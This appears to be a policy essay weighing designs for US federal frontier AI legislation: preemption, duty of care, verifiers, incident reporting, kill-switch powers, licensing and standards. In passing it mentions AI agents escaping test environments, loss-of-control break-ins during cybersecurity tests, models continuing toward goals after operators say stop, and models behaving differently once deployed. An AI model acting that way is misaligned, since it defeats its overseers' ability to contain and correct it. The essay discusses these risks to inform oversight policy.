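The three December bills leave stronger state laws in place, which is a recent change. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while still letting states regulate how people use them. Federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

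The sponsors mainly argued for consistency. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, Democratic cosponsor Scott Peters praised the July bill for offering uniform standards in place of a patchwork of fifty states' laws. Their concern is reasonable because developers sell the same model everywhere.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. LawAI argued that it made an otherwise good framework worse than nothing. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raised the question of where development ends and deployment begins. Companies keep adjusting models after release, so courts could spend much of the three years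 deciding where the line falls. State attorneys general would have kept a role in enforcement, but the federal government could have frozen a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The start date of a federal override of state laws matters more than its length. If Congress overrode state laws as soon as the bill was signed but federal duties began a year later, no binding safety rules would apply to developers during that year. That gap looks risky given the record of self-driving cars, where California acted against Cruise much sooner than federal officials did. The case for an override is much stronger once a federal standard is in force, because a second set of state tests would then add costs with little benefit.

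By July the sponsors had narrowed the override to three functions, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Congress to let states go further than federal law. They also wanted the government, not the companies, to write the standards.

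### A duty of care and private testers

A group of senators had tried a different design, which *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes based on Reuters' reporting. Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, companies could challenge a block in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. In September, Semafor described this bill as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

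A duty of care can begin on the day a law passes, because it is a general duty that requires no written standards. But, as with the lawsuits over hip implants, a court would judge the developer's care only after somebody had been hurt.

The senators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of "independent judges." Europe's experience with notified bodies for medical devices supports some caution about outside testers, because their checks were too weak and too few of them requalified in time. To avoid weak checks, the July FRONTIER text requires verifiers to be independent of the industry. A verifier could lose its license if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it.

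It does less to ensure there are enough verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another proposal for compulsory testing, points out that somebody would have to build a market of private assessors from scratch. With about five frontier developers to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent. That seems right for now, if the government can hire the people.

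### Expertise first

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the clearest version of this order in September 2025. Their bill would have required the Energy Department to set up a testing program within 90 days (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Developers above a computing threshold would have had to submit their models before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have sent Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the program's findings (bill text, Congress.wiki).

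If Congress had passed the bill the day it was proposed, testing would have started by the end of December 2025, over three months before Anthropic announced that Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. Officials might still have struggled to judge the model, but they would have had some practice.

A narrower House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Commerce Department's testing center to track how much AI research AI systems can do themselves. The office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support international work on ways to pace AI development.

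The earlier cases support this order well, since China's local financial offices and the FAA's drone inspectors both took on work they were not prepared for. But the SEC's late crowdfunding rules show that expertise alone doesn't make an agency quick.

AI differs from those cases in two ways. There are so few frontier developers that a fairly small staff could follow every major model, which the FAA could never have done with drones. But what the staff learn goes out of date much faster, because a test that every model fails one year may be easy the next.

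Hiring experts also does not restrain anyone by itself. If these steps were taken strictly in order, Congress would wait a year for a plan, pass a law, and then wait for an agency to write rules. Hiring experts makes sense as a first step only if something else starts at the same time.

### Reporting first

Reporting can start quickly because officials need only receive the information. NHTSA began collecting crash reports under a 2021 order, and California's frontier AI law took effect about three months after the governor signed it.

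A legislature could also ask for data on near misses and the amount of use, which NHTSA's crash reports lack. AI companies could report how much people use each model, and the burden on officials would be small because there are only a few companies.

The July FRONTIER text improves on California's law in one respect. It counts a loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, while California requires a death or an injury. The federal version could have covered the break-ins of summer 2026, but it does not define "loss of control," so a company might have argued that its model was only pursuing its assigned task.

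The comparison with cars fails because a model can be copied. The same definition also covers theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A carmaker that reports a bad brake can recall the cars, but a developer that reports stolen weights cannot get them back. Prompt notice is also of little help if the first incident could kill many people.

Someone also has to read the reports, and the FAA mostly failed to read those from drone operators. This is the best reason to hire experts and require reports at the same time.

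### Emergency powers first

The SAFE draft takes this approach, as do bills for an AI "kill switch" in both chambers. Three AI bills had no timetable for a vote in September: Senator John Kennedy's kill switch bill, Hawley's bill, and Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, defended the House version by saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*).

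Emergency powers have worked better than any other tool used in earlier interim periods. Arizona and California restricted Uber, Cruise and Waymo within days or weeks, without first proving that a company had broken a technical standard.

Those orders worked partly because the harm happened in the street, where police and passers-by saw it. Officials often cannot see what a model does inside a company, as with the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. An order that stops a release would leave the model running on the developer's own computers. The SAFE evaluators would also look at internal use, but most of the draft's measures start 18 months after the halt power does.

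Open models are even harder to halt, because once a developer has published the weights, an order can stop only the copies the developer runs. To be useful, the order has to come before publication, so officials need to know about the model in advance.

The government could also misuse its power over models, as the dispute over the June 2026 export controls showed. Jacobs said the SAFE draft's power is for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A published test like this, with an appeal to a court as in the Senate negotiators' draft, would be considerably better than what developers face now.

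### Licenses first

A license requirement would give AI developers a reason to press for standards, as the drone ban did for drone companies. The worst feature of the drone ban was its queue of applicants, which might be much shorter for AI because a federal regulator would hear from about five large companies instead of thousands of small ones.

But those companies change their models constantly, so a regulator has to decide which changes need a new approval. The chain of clearances behind the ASR hip shows how this can go wrong. The July FRONTIER text gives the Under Secretary 180 days to define a "substantial modification." Under a licensing law, that definition could matter as much as the license, because a loose one would let a company build a very different model through a series of updates without a new approval.

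Congress would also have to decide what happens if the testers run late. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes a proposal under which a developer could release its model if the government had not finished testing in time. In its view, such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's staffing. American drug law worked in a similar way before 1962, and it kept thalidomide off the market because an FDA reviewer kept finding the application incomplete and each new submission restarted the review period. Review with a deadline can therefore work, but the outcome depends on having a stubborn and competent reviewer.

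A license could also protect a developer from lawsuits. The Supreme Court blocked most claims over a catheter because the FDA had approved its design in detail. If a government-approved model causes a disaster, its developer will probably argue that the approval blocks claims in the same way. The Institute for Security and Technology wants developers to stay liable for severe harm, with no blanket protection.

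The strongest reason to put licenses first is that some decisions cannot be undone, most clearly the decision to publish a dangerous model's weights. Requiring a license only for that step would address this concern and leave most of the industry alone. The White House framework does nearly the reverse, reviewing closed models and exempting open ones. However, developers abroad could publish similar models anyway, so an American license would at best delay the spread of such models.

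### Standards first

In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, write standards for frontier models. The government and outside groups would then test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies complied, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her staff left the penalties for later negotiation.

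This is the fairest order for developers because they would know the requirements before anyone enforced them. It also takes the longest when there are no existing specifications to copy, as the European committees working on AI found. If Congress delayed every duty until a complete set of AI standards existed, the wait could resemble the one for driving software.

Some AI standards would be easy to write, though. A simple rule on isolating tests would address one topic on Cantwell's list, AI agents escaping their testing environments. Rules on who may copy a model's weights could borrow from ordinary computer security. A legislature can put these standards first, before taking up the hard question of how dangerous a model is.

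AI standards will also become outdated, as NHTSA's early tire standard did. Cantwell wants NIST to update its standards as risks change, but updates go through the slow part of American rulemaking too. An agency might do better to put the lasting requirements in a rule and the test questions in guidance, which it can replace quickly.

### What an 18-month wait costs

Hashim and colleagues call the wait the biggest problem with the SAFE draft, given how quickly AI is advancing. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions in many academic fields, give a rough measure of that pace. In the paper of the same name, Phan and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 8 percent in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. That is a gain of 66 points in 22 months, or an average of about 54 points per 18 months.

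If Congress had passed a law in January 2025 with the same delay as the SAFE draft, most of its duties would have begun in July 2026, after Mythos and the export controls and at about the time of the first disclosed break-ins. Legislators would have written it when the best model got about one question in 12 right.

The benchmark is a poor measure of danger, however, because it only tests whether a model can answer questions with known answers. It does not test whether the model can break into a computer network, help someone make a weapon, or keep working toward a goal after its operators tell it to stop, and it does not measure a company's safeguards. The two scores are also not strictly comparable, because Fable 5.2 used tools and later models may have been trained on the questions, many of which have been public since 2025. Still, the scores show that a requirement based on what models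 could do at the start of an 18-month wait may be badly out of date by the end.

How much harm would occur during the wait depends on the chance of a disaster, which is disputed. Some protection would remain, because the SAFE draft leaves the state laws in force and gives the Commerce Secretary the halt power.

The opposite mistake is to set a deadline that no agency can meet. The July FRONTIER text allows 180 days for its rules and requires ordinary notice and comment. A 90-day White House review, a 30-day comment period and a quick 45-day second review would take 165 of those days. An office that might still be hiring would have 15 days to draft the rule and answer the comments. Reviewers could move faster, and an agency with good cause can issue an interim final rule, but an ordinary rule would almost certainly be late.

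By that measure, 18 months is a sensible, possibly short, allowance for writing standards. In the earlier cases, agencies that missed Congress's deadlines took two to six times as long as allowed. At that rate, an 18-month wait would become three to nine years, unless the duties began on the fixed date even if the standards weren't ready.

The better criticism of the SAFE draft is that it applies one long delay to very different tasks. Hiring evaluators and writing tests may well take 18 months, but incident reporting and a basic rule on isolating models during cybersecurity tests do not need that long. Introducing those two earlier would shorten the most avoidable part of the gap.

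### Objections to licensing early

Critics of early licensing worry that AI companies would write their own rules. OpenAI argued for licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Companies can easily influence a regulator that has to learn the subject from them, as Collingridge's account of interests gathering around a technology would predict.

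Supporters of licensing can reply that companies try to influence any system, including a voluntary one. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. If he is right, companies' influence is at least as likely to produce weak rules as a burdensome license that keeps rivals out. Government testers with published criteria would be harder to influence quietly than the officials who now run a secret framework.

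A second objection is that licenses protect the companies that already dominate. This is a serious risk if the law exempts models already on the market. Congress would then have to choose, as it did with medical devices in 1976, between protecting incumbents and opening a loophole like the 510(k) route.

Size thresholds are the usual way to spare smaller companies. Obernolte's office argues that tying duties to development spending does this, and under the July text a company would need to have spent at least $10 billion before a verifier judged its safeguards. An assessment costs little by comparison. But spending is an imperfect measure of danger, because a company may find a cheaper way to build an equally capable model. The July text also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it lets the Under Secretary raise that threshold but not lower it. If training becomes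 more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could extend the law to cover them again.

The hardest objection is that nobody can yet measure what a license would have to certify. An official could test whether a model answers dangerous questions or breaks into a practice network. Passing would show only that the testers had not found a problem, and a capable model might behave differently once thousands of people were using it. NHTSA gave a similar reason in 2020 for not judging self-driving cars.

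One reply is that the government already makes such decisions. It held back GPT-5.6 in June and then cleared it, so the choice is whether the imperfect tests used for licensing are published or secret. Another is that a license can depend on things officials can check today, such as whether the company has secured the model's weights, isolated its test systems and let in outside evaluators. A developer that met all these conditions could still release a dangerous model, but it would be less likely to do so by accident, and the outside evaluators would be learning what later tests should measure.
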